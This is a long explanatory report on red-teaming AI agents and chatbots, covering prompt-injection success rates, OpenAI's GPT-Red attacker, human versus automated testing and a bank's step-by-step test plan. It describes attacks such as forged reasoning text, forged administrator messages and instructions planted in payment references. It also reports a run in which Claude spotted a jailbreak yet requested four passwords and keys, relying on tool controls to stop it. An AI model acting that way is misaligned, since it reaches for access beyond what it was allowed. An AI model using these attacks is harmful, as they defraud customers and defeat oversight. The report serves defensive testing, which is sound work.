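Some newer models do far better. In Anthropic's own browser test, which Saban cites, the attack success rate was 49% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Sonnet 4.6. In the competition, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers still succeeded against every model at least once and that more capable models weren't consistently safer.

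Tests from late 2026 suggest the problem persists. Damianakis and Psounis used an automated attacker that rewrites failed injections. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it found at least one working injection for more than 90% of the techniques on their list. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most robust model they tried, but some injections still worked against it. They also cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker kept to one technique. The attackers in these tests knew more about their target than most outsiders would, so the figures don't predict how often real attacks succeed.

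### Limits on what the agent can do

If testing and training can't remove these weaknesses, a retailer might do better to restrict the agent. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and prevent outside text from controlling its actions. In the invented case, a refund tool that checked the purchase date itself would block the coat refund, however persuasive the shopper was.

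Limiting what an AI agent can pay out can reduce losses by more than a safer model would. Suppose 200 dishonest shoppers a month try to get a $500 refund from a retailer's agent and 10% succeed, which costs the retailer $10,000. A safer model that halved the success rate would save $5,000. If the agent could pay at most $50 without human approval, the same 20 successes would cost $1,000, saving $9,000.

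The experiments also suggest that hard limits work better than extra instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira used software to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from tool results. Leaks fell in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions, although the models kept attempting the calls about as often. Nakash and colleagues reminded agents of the relevant rules before every reply, but their attacker still succeeded at least once in four tries in more than 80% of cases. Two defences that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried reduced failures by only 8% to 9%.

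This is a good argument for setting limits first, but somebody still has to find out which limits are missing. If software checks each payment separately, a shopper could get round the $50 cap by asking for ten $50 refunds. The same software might also allow the bank transfer after the caller's admission about payroll. Limits can also hurt honest people. If the retailer banned gift-card refunds altogether, a shopper whose card really had closed might get nothing. This is why Hashemi Rad and colleagues pair every attack with a legitimate request.

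A model may also act on the assumption that its tools enforce limits. In one run that Cartagena and Teixeira describe, Claude identified a jailbreak in its written reasoning, then concluded that the tools' access controls would determine what was allowed. It went on to request four passwords and access keys. The controls blocked the requests, but without them Claude would have received all four. The retailer should therefore fix its refund tool before anyone spends a week trying to persuade the agent, and then have its testers try the ten small refunds.

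## Domain experts compared with automated attackers

An automated attacker could try the ten small refunds in seconds and thousands of variations overnight. Automated attackers cost less per attempt than people, and on some shared benchmarks they now succeed more often. A hospital might reasonably ask why it should take pharmacists off the wards for a week to do the same job more slowly.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

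The best evidence for automation is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections, and announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe its training by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defender models learn by competing with each other. A typical round goes like this:

1. The training software picks a defender and an ordinary task for it, such as answering a question from a set of files.
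2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send out a password.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft before submitting a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
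5. The defender does its task with the final attack in place. The attacker scores if the attack works, and the defender scores if it resists and completes the task.
6. The software updates both models so that whatever scored becomes more likely next time.

Early in training, the attacker used crude commands to ignore previous instructions. As the defenders learned to resist these, it produced subtler attacks, including forged text in the style of a defender's own reasoning, which the defender then followed as if it were its own. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against several defenders pushed it to look for each one's weakness.

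OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues had analysed, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate, so the 13% is probably how often a typical human attack worked, not the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke. Anyone could enter the competition, and Dziemian and colleagues note that experience varied and that a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

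Contestants also knew the exact action the agent had to take, and the organisers had already decided where the planted text would go. In one scenario, the goal was to make an email assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read. The organisers had worked out that this would be harmful, so neither the contestants nor GPT-Red had to. In Gaikwad's terms, the comparison measures search efficiency but not threat-model expansion.

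Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it hasn't tried. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. OpenAI continues to use human and outside testers.

GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a working AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. GPT-Red then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It used forged details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This is close to what a customer would want from a tester, except that people chose the goals.

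A hospital can't use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it in-house, but the hospital can copy part of the method. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants when it had to write an attack without testing it first, and did much better when it could test attacks on the target.

Customers also benefit indirectly, because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. Some of that resistance may be specific to GPT-Red, but GPT-5.6 also resisted the human attacks that OpenAI replayed from the competition. A pharmacist who spent the week rewording ordinary prompt injections would mostly be repeating work that the vendor can do better.

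### Other comparisons

Less than a year earlier, people had outperformed an automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which compared the two on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. Together, the human contestants broke every scenario, while the search broke 69%. But the search had only one run per scenario, of up to 800 tries, while many people tried each one. If 300 people each had a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, and their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.98<sup>300</sup>). Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A hospital that assigns four pharmacists to testing should probably expect results closer to those of the individual contestants than to those of the whole group.

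*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) studied 1,674 people who attacked practice systems on a site run by Dreadnode. Dreadnode builds automated testing tools and employs the researchers. People who used any automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Participants chose their own methods, though, and people who can write an attack script are probably better attackers to begin with.

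The differences in speed are harder to interpret. *AIRTBench* (2025) timed AI agents on challenges from the same site. On one challenge, models took 0.4 to 1.4 minutes, while people took 41.6 hours on average. If human time was measured from the first attempt to the successful one, as Mulla and colleagues measured it, those hours include sleep and days off. None of the agents solved the two challenges that took people longest, though newer models might.

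The claim that automation can cut red teaming from weeks to hours also comes from Dreadnode. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain English, chooses from more than 45 attack methods, and runs and scores the attacks. In about three hours, without anyone writing code, the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model toward 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware.

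The reported success rate of 85% is 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. Only 401 of the attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks, and another 20 got partial compliance. The model refused the other 253, so at least 152 of the findings must have come from refused attacks.

Dheekonda and colleagues didn't time expert operators on the same job, and they expect a comprehensive assessment to take days. The goals came from a ready-made list of harms, so the time saved was in assembling and running attacks. The researchers let the operator decide what to test and how much risk is acceptable. In a hospital, those decisions could easily take longer than three hours.

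### Dividing the work

Whether experts are worth their cost depends on which tasks they do. The table splits a test of the ward assistant into five tasks.

| Task | Example on the ward | Who seems best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the harm | The assistant confuses two drugs with similar names | Experts, with a model to draft a list |
| Supplying the first scenario | A nurse asks for a dose using the ward's abbreviation | Experts and models together |
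| Searching for variants | Misspellings, other wordings, other pairs of drugs | Software |
| Recognising failure | The dose in the answer belongs to the other drug | Software where a rule settles it, experts elsewhere |
| Rating severity | Would anyone notice before the patient got it? | Experts, though the evidence is thin |

At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues start with the possible harm and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. They think people are needed to set priorities and define new kinds of harm, among other jobs. This is an experienced team's judgment, but they haven't tested it against an alternative. Models can also suggest harms. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, from the GPT-4 era, describes using a model to brainstorm goals such as how to steal a car or build a bomb, which non-experts could also think of. The FinGuard team got further by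 drawing its list of violations from regulators' documents and having experts check it. A bank could do the same and ask its compliance officers to concentrate on what the list leaves out.

The idea of combining experts and machines in the first scenario comes partly from *Organization Matters*, the interview study of 17 people in China who do red teaming or related work. One interviewee, a university researcher, proposed that experts from different fields write starter examples and principles for automated tools, which otherwise have nothing to build on in an unfamiliar field. The study didn't test this proposal. Another interviewee had tried something similar without domain experts, on a team that needed a large amount of convincing misinformation to test a model but had few good examples. ChatGPT rewrote each example in several ways, and the whole team adopted the method.

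Software is better at trying many variants of an attack. In one challenge that Mulla and colleagues describe, a chatbot had to keep the contents of a database table called "concessions" secret. An automated session extracted the contents on its 614th attempt, with a request to show "confessions" instead. Few people would have kept going that long. But people can find shortcuts. In a different challenge, someone extracted a secret string in 12 attempts by asking the model to invent a riddle about it and write out only the answer. A script could then try that idea on hundreds of other systems.

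Automated judges are less reliable at recognising failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and ran judges from them on the same responses. The judges disagreed enough to change conclusions about how models compared. Some counted any non-refusal as harmful, while others counted only responses that could plausibly cause harm.

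People without the right knowledge aren't a dependable substitute for experts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 100-point differences between harm ratings for requests that had the same dangerous meaning but different wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that models can judge simple questions well enough, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but they use specialists for fields such as medicine. Customers don't need an expert to find out whether a refund agent sent a gift card, because software can check the payment log.

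The Dreadnode tool scores severity automatically, but Dheekonda and colleagues warn that model judges can overestimate it and let operators change the score. They don't report how often operators would need to. Experts can also write down their judgments for others to apply. In early 2025, Microsoft's team was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines set out scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and possible harms sorted by severity. Pharmacists could write similar guidelines for dosing errors and then read only the doubtful cases themselves.

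### The missing experiment

No published study seems to compare domain experts with non-experts given the same system, time and instructions, or with a current model given the same sector documents. The medical and financial exercises described earlier mixed experts with engineers and didn't separate the two groups' findings.

One reason may be that people who study red teaming rarely work with domain experts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that none of their 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although a few had done so on other projects. Only one of the 17 people in *Organization Matters* was an outside domain expert.

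An experiment to test this wouldn't be hard to design. A hospital could give four groups the same number of hours with its ward assistant: pharmacists, security testers, security testers with the dosing protocols and past incident reports, and people running a current model with the same documents. Clinicians could then count the distinct harms that mattered, without knowing which group had found them. Until somebody does this, the case for experts rests on the experience of teams like Microsoft's and on individual findings that probably took expertise, such as the wrong answer about a heart attack without ST elevation.

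### Weaknesses of expert testing

Expert time is expensive. Ten pharmacists testing for eight hours at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, not including the cost of covering their shifts. The prompt-injection competition had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 in prizes per attack. But cost per attack is a poor measure of the pharmacists' work, because their job is to find a few serious errors that nobody had listed.

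Experts also disagree. In the study of clinical responses described earlier, one physician's labels were so implausible that researchers threw them out. A hospital that relies on a single reviewer may not find out that the reviewer is unusually strict or lenient.

Experience in a field can also be too narrow. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* worked on an AI therapy product and had invited psychologists to advise on it. They recommended standard questionnaires, which worked well in clinics but often confused or annoyed users when the AI sent them. The psychologists didn't know how people behave with a chatbot. Another interviewee said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in the same places and become less creative. Hospital staff who helped set up the ward assistant could have the same problem.

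Organisations can also waste expertise. The outside expert in the study, a specialist in risk and crisis management, wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat words from a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, though a language model could have written most of the prompts.

Finally, expert tests are hard to repeat. Nasr and colleagues point out that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, which makes their results hard to compare. People also tend to try each question only a few times. If the ward assistant gives a wrong dose one time in twenty, a pharmacist who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the error. A script that sends the same question 50 times would miss it only about 8% of the time (0.95<sup>50</sup>). Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias this way, sending each prompt 50 times and labelling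 the images by hand. If a hospital saves its pharmacists' questions, software can rerun them after every update, and the pharmacists need to look only at answers that changed.

### Whether a model can supply the sector knowledge

Current models can draw on a great deal of published medicine and financial regulation, and they can read a customer's policies much faster than its employees can. Reading the company's policy probably helped the automated attacker in IBM's airline experiment. If a hospital gave a model its dosing protocols, the model could probably spot an outdated one sooner than a pharmacist would. General knowledge of a field is therefore becoming a weaker reason to bring in an expert.

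However, the documents have to be the right ones. In the simulated bank described earlier, an agent did worse when it had to find the right policies itself. That agent was defending the bank rather than attacking it, but an automated tester could have the same difficulty with a hospital's files.

Much of the relevant knowledge may not be in any file. In the refund example, the call-centre supervisor knew that staff recorded real approvals in the notes field. A model might work this out from old notes, if somebody thought to provide the notes and privacy rules allowed it. On a ward, the written procedure may require a second person to check every draft order, while all the nurses know nobody does this at three in the morning. A model could learn that by interviewing the nurses, but the knowledge would still come from them.

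A hospital can find out with little effort how much its own experts would add. It could give a current model its protocols and past incident reports, ask for a list of ways the assistant might fail, and have two pharmacists cross out the unrealistic failures and add any that are missing. The more they add, the stronger the case for giving them the full week.

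## How a customer runs a test, step by step

The fullest public account of organisations testing their own AI applications comes from Singapore. In February 2025 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired 17 organisations that deploy AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealth-management clients, an airport's chatbot and a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports.

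The pilot shows how people run such tests, but not how often the applications failed, because the organisers didn't ask to see the results. Its rules required an outside firm to do the testing, so it can't show how well a hospital or bank would test an application with only its own staff. Five of the 17 participants were closer to vendors than to customers, since they had built their applications for other businesses to use.

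IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide to testing for inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and weakness to adversarial prompts. It draws on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. In October 2026 IMDA added a second kit for AI agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that this kit covers both the outcome and how the agent reached it, including which tools it used and whether it stayed within its permissions.

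Suppose a bank has bought a customer-service chatbot that can explain loans, read a customer's recent transactions and update contact details. The bank has a few weeks to test it before launch.

### Choosing harms and writing threat models

The bank first has to decide which harms matter most. Most organisations in the pilot were concerned about accuracy and robustness, industry-specific rules, and offensive or dangerous content. Some started from a published list of risks and rated each one for their application. Others began by asking what would matter most to the organisation and the people affected. The AI Verify Foundation found that using a list was more reassuring where regulation was a concern, but asking the question directly was faster. A bank could start with the question and then check a list for anything it had missed.

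A customer needs to ask who can put text where the application will read it, as well as who can type into it. Whoever wrote the hidden instruction in the referral letter described earlier got it to the ward assistant without logging in. One of IMDA's examples therefore needs some care. IMDA says that data leaks and adversarial prompts could be less of a concern for a chatbot that summarises medical histories and suggests how urgently a patient needs treatment, because only staff use it. IMDA does recommend at least a small test even for risks that seem minor.

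The bank then turns each harm into a threat model:

| Who | What they do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An honest customer | Asks about repaying a loan early | The chatbot leaves out the fee, and the customer repays |
| A fraudster with a stolen password | Asks to change the phone number on the account | The bank sends its security codes to the fraudster |
| An outsider with no login | Sends the customer one cent, with an instruction to the chatbot in the payment reference | The chatbot tells the customer to ring a fake fraud hotline |

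A technical tester might be quicker than a loan officer to think of the third attack, but the loan officer knows which fees customers tend to overlook.

IMDA advises setting the pass mark before the test, so that nobody can move it to suit the results. For some harms, no failures are acceptable, a requirement IMDA calls a "hard gate". Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but even one failure involving harmful specialist advice calls for investigation. The bank might accept a few clumsy answers about opening hours, but not a single disclosure of another customer's balance.

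### Assembling the testers

For an open-ended search, IMDA says the team could combine domain experts, people who know how to attack AI systems, and the application's intended users. The bank might choose two compliance officers, a fraud investigator, a call-centre employee, a loan officer and two security testers. A few of its customers could show how people really ask about loans.

Organisations in the pilot tended to underestimate how much they would need from their experts, who had to help choose the risks, define success, label test data, check automated judges and interpret the results. Many of the pilot's tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. If the bank's testers write 60 scenarios at 20 minutes each and mark 600 responses at two minutes each, those two jobs alone take 40 hours.

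The bank can also hire outsiders. In July 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Each project lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study or report, but not to regulatory approval, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The testing partner always runs the tests, and the results stay confidential, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One of the applications is a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital can ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses.

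The foundation accredited its first five testing firms in October 2026. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing, so the bank should check that a firm's accreditation covers the work it needs. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* explains that an assessment doesn't cover changes made after the test, and that the organisation buying the assessment remains responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

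### Obtaining a realistic test copy

Once the bank has permission to test, it needs a copy of the application that can fail without causing harm. In the pilot, most testers used their own testing platforms, and at least two got access to a staging environment, a separate copy for testing before release. Five of the 17 tests ran into confidentiality, privacy or security constraints, and five had trouble with the application's programming interface or its speed.

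The copy should have the same model version, instructions, documents, guardrails and user permissions as the real chatbot. A tester who has access to every account can't learn what an ordinary customer could reach. The customers in the copy should be fictional, and the contact-details tool should record requested changes without making them. The bank can also give each fictional customer a unique balance, such as $4,317.62, so that software can search every response for a balance that shouldn't be there.

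The bank also needs logs of what the chatbot retrieved and which tools it called. Without them, testers might see a wrong fee but not know whether the chatbot found an old document or misread the current one. A lack of such records hampered four tests in the pilot. Advai, a British testing firm, used information about each hand-off inside a fact-checking agent to refine its attacks.

### Writing the scenarios

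Thirteen of the 17 organisations in the pilot had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to test content safety in applications for the public. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), a case study of a public health chatbot, concludes that fixed or universal test sets don't adequately capture the context of real applications. Most testers created data for the particular application, and many added red teaming or simulations of unusual cases.

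Old records are a good place to start, but they may need to be relabelled and stripped of personal details. The bank could take questions from its call-centre recordings and complaints, then ask the experts what those leave out. Complaints come only from people who noticed a problem, so few are likely to come from customers who never learned they could have avoided a fee.

Testers can use language models to expand a small set of questions written by people. Fourtitude wrote 68 questions on subjects such as race and religion to test its customer-service chatbot, which is used in Southeast Asia. AIDX, a testing firm, used language models to turn the questions into 680 adversarial prompts and then applied ten attack techniques. For the fact-checking agent, Advai started with public benchmarks for a quick first impression, then added 386 prompts written by people because the public ones didn't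 reflect misinformation on WhatsApp.

Each scenario should specify who is asking, what the chatbot can see, what the tester types and what counts as failure. To test for planted instructions, IMDA suggests listing the outside sources the application reads, putting hostile text in them and then making an ordinary request. In the bank's third threat model, the tester puts an instruction in a payment reference, logs in as the customer and asks, "What did I spend last week?" The chatbot fails if its response includes the fake hotline.

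As a rule of thumb, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The bank's testers write 60 scenarios about loans and account security. They write a separate set of ordinary requests to check whether the chatbot refuses too much.

### Testing inside the application

A correct final answer can hide a mistake in an earlier step. Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, found this when it tested an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. The application uses a version of Claude to extract eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and then recommends follow-up according to US guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the hospital and the consulting company SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised reports.

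Before the pilot, the hospital had been scoring the summaries with a popular automatic measure. Such a measure may give every fact equal weight, but a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless. The new test had separate stages:

1. Medical experts recorded the correct facts and recommendation for each report.
2. The hospital changed the application's instructions so that it listed the eight facts in a fixed format.
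3. A script compared those facts with the experts' facts.
4. A second check compared the application's recommendation with the experts'.
5. The testers also wrote the guidelines as rules in code, so that software could work out which recommendation followed from the application's own facts.

Sometimes the application got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because several findings can lead to the same advice. For instance, if either a large polyp or a high number of polyps calls for an early repeat examination, an application could miscount the polyps and still recommend the right date because it got the size right. A tester who looked only at recommendations would mark this case as a success, but the same counting error could delay the next patient's examination.

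The work took about 30 hours, and the testers didn't need a language model to judge the answers for these checks. But the rules in their code missed some unusual cases, and they didn't check the experts' answers for consistency during the pilot. They also thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones. The pilot tested accuracy on past cases, and nobody tried to fool the application, but a red team can use the same method. In the bank's case, a tester could check separately whether the chatbot found the current fee schedule, read the right line and included the fee in its response.

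### Running each scenario more than once

Language models can give different responses to the same question, so the bank runs each of its 60 scenarios ten times, each in a new conversation. Thirty of the 600 runs fail.

| Failed runs out of ten | Number of scenarios | Total failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 48 | 0 |
| **All scenarios** | **60** | **30** |

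The failure rate is 5% if the bank counts runs (30 of 600) and 20% if it counts scenarios that failed at least once (12 of 60). The 20% is the share of scenarios that need attention. A report that gives only one figure could make the chatbot look fairly good or rather bad, depending on which it gives. As with other red-teaming results, neither figure predicts how many customers will get a bad response.

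If the bank had run each scenario only once, it would have found about three of the 12 problems on average. Some of the 48 scenarios that passed all ten runs may also have problems, because a scenario that fails one time in 20 has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

The 600 runs also provide less evidence than 600 different scenarios would. One scenario produced a third of the failures, and without it the rate would be 3.4%. If the bank treated every run as independent, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points on either side of the 5%. Allowing for failures clustering in a few scenarios widens the margin to about 3.8 points, and that still assumes that the 60 scenarios are a random sample of some larger set. The bank can rerun the same scenarios to measure how often each one fails, but it should write new ones to learn about more situations.

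Repeating a question word for word shows how much chance affects the response. To find out whether the chatbot can handle different customers, the bank also needs to vary the question with misspellings, other languages and longer conversations. The bank should record which original each variant came from, or 50 versions of the same question may look like 50 separate problems.

### Judging the responses

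Before anyone marks a response, the experts have to agree on what counts as a failure. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", a common measure of whether a response agrees with its source. In one version, a response passes only if the source supports it. In another, it passes as long as the source doesn't contradict it. Suppose the chatbot says that early repayment is free, and the document it found doesn't mention fees. The document neither supports nor contradicts the response, so the response fails the first version but passes the second.

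Software can apply simple rules, such as checking whether a phone number changed. For less clear-cut questions, pilot participants used human judges and language models, each in 13 or 14 of the 17 tests. In a guest article in the foundation's report, Shahul E.S. of the testing company Ragas recommends recording the reason for each mark a person gives, because these reasons can help improve the instructions for a language model acting as judge.

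To calibrate a model judge, the bank compares the judge's marks with those of experts. Suppose the compliance officers mark all 600 responses by hand and find 30 failures. The judge then marks the same responses. It catches 27 of the failures, a recall of 90%, but also flags 57 of the 570 acceptable responses, a false positive rate of 10%. Since the judge flagged 84 responses in total, the bank would estimate a failure rate of 14% from its marks alone, when the true rate in the test was 5%.

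This judge is too inaccurate to produce the bank's official figure, but it can still save time. In the next test, the officers could read only the responses it flags and a random sample of the others. They need the sample because the judge missed three failures, and they would never find such misses by reading only flagged responses. The judge's 90% recall is also uncertain because it is based on only 30 failures. The true recall could plausibly be as low as 73%, or lower still because those failures came from just 12 scenarios.

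The bank should adjust the judge's instructions using some scenarios and check the judge on others. Otherwise the judge may agree with the officers only on the scenarios used to adjust it. The bank should repeat the check when the judge or the chatbot changes.

### When a test finds no failures

Forty-eight of the bank's scenarios passed all ten runs, but they may still fail sometimes. Under the rule of three, if *n* independent runs produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean result would be unlikely if the failure rate were higher.

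For ten clean runs, the rule gives a limit of 30%. The exact figure is 26%; the rule is less accurate for small numbers of runs. A scenario could therefore fail one time in four and still pass the bank's test. That may be tolerable for a question about opening hours, but not for a request for another person's balance.

The bank needs many more runs for its hard gates. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Thousands of runs may be practical if software can recognise the failure. But the result applies only to the kind of request tested, and an attacker who fails with that kind can try another.

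The pilot report contains an error on this subject. In a guest article, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per category of risk. IMDA repeats the figure in its Starter Kit. In fact, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once in 10,000 independent runs is only about 63%:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.63

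So more than a third of such tests would find nothing. To have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about 92,000 runs:

ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000

For 95% confidence, the rule of three gives about 30,000 tests. Mohiuddin argued that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct figure strengthens that argument. If a failure would be disastrous even at one in 10,000, the bank would do better to make it impossible, for example by giving the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's account.

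### Rating severity and fixing the causes

The bank should decide what to fix first by how much harm a failure could cause, rather than by the number of failed runs. If the question about a branch's holiday hours failed all ten times and the scenario with the fake hotline failed only once, the hotline would still be far more urgent, because a customer who calls it could lose their savings. IMDA similarly warns that an application with 99% accuracy may still be unsafe if the remaining 1% includes critical failures.

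At least two experts should rate each failure independently, considering how bad the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how many people it might affect. For example, if 2,000 customers a month ask about repaying a loan early and the chatbot omits the fee one time in ten, about 200 of them will get an incomplete answer each month, even if nobody attacks the bank.

The logs then help the bank find the cause. The bank can replace an outdated fee schedule itself, but it may need the vendor to stop the chatbot from following instructions in payment references. In the meantime, it could keep those references out of the text the model reads. This would be safer than telling the model to ignore them, but the chatbot could no longer tell customers what a payment was for.

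After a fix, the bank should rerun the whole set, including the ordinary requests, because IMDA warns that correcting one problem in an application's instructions can cause another. It also needs enough runs to know whether the fix worked. If the fix did nothing, a scenario that used to fail one time in ten would still pass all ten new runs 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). It takes 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Ten clean runs are convincing for the question that failed every time.

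The test may show that the original pass mark was too strict or too lenient. IMDA allows an organisation to change it if it has evidence and records its reasons. For example, the bank could accept more mistakes in draft letters if an employee checks every letter, but it should first find out whether employees do.

### Testing again after updates

The bank keeps its scenarios as regression tests, which it reruns to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. For each one it saves the exact wording, the fictional customer's records, the versions of the documents, the user's permissions and the marking rule. If it saves only the question about early repayment, it won't know a year later which fee the chatbot should have given.

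It should keep the 48 scenarios that passed as well as the 12 that failed, because tests based only on old failures would miss reversals like those in the ChatGPT study.

IMDA recommends repeating the tests after significant changes to the model, the instructions, the application's design or the systems connected to it. For routine reviews, a smaller selection is enough. The bank could run its hard-gate scenarios every week and the whole set after each vendor update. If a scenario that always passed before an update fails once in ten runs afterward, the bank can run it another 100 times before deciding whether the update made performance worse, unless the failure is serious enough to stop the launch immediately.

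The bank also has to update the set. Customers' complaints will bring up situations that nobody thought of, and new loans will make some of the old answers wrong. If the bank gives the vendor the exact wording of the scenarios the system failed, it should keep some variants to itself, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts.

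## Permission to test and reporting findings to the vendor

The bank's fake-hotline test uses a fictional customer and the bank's own payment data, but another company owns the model that reads the payment reference. That company may forbid anyone to attack its model without permission. If the bank bought the chatbot from a software firm that rents the model through a cloud service, the bank may have to check the terms of the software firm, the cloud provider and the model's owner.

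### What vendors allow

Vendors usually let customers ask ordinary questions and check the answers, but their rules on deliberate attacks differ. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. The table's information on Microsoft comes from an April 2025 copy of the company's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*, since revised, and from its undated guide for Azure cloud customers.

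| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | "model evaluation and benchmarking", within limits | Using Claude to test the customer's own computer systems | Attacks on the customer's own applications, including "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt" |
| Needs approval | Otherwise banned uses, case by case | Jailbreaking and prompt injection, which need "prior authorization from Anthropic" | On Azure, nothing from Microsoft, but hired testers need the customer's written permission |
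| Banned | "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Using several accounts to avoid detection | Reaching other customers' data, extracting the model's weights, overloading the service |
| Possible penalty | Loss of access, with a right to appeal | Warning, throttling, suspension or termination | Suspension, termination or legal action |

OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited" safety testing in the policy. A pharmacist who checks the ward assistant's doses is probably doing evaluation, which OpenAI allows, while a colleague who tries a jailbreak is circumventing a safeguard. The hospital could argue that it solicited the test itself, but asking first would be safer.

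Anthropic's rule is clearer and would probably cover the bank's payment-reference test. It also binds customers who use Claude through a cloud provider or inside another firm's product.

Some vendors require testing and restrict it in the same document. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, tells customers in its policy of 13 January 2025 not to "intentionally circumvent safety filters". It also requires those who use AI for consequential decisions, such as diagnosis or lending, to evaluate the risks and test appropriately. A bank could meet both demands by checking accuracy with ordinary questions, but it wouldn't learn much about how fraudsters might exploit the system.

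The May 2025 version of OpenAI's customer contract similarly makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether the output suits its use, but forbids it from bypassing "safety mitigations". A customer that bypasses them loses the contract's protection against claims for indirect damages. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so a customer should check which version it signed.

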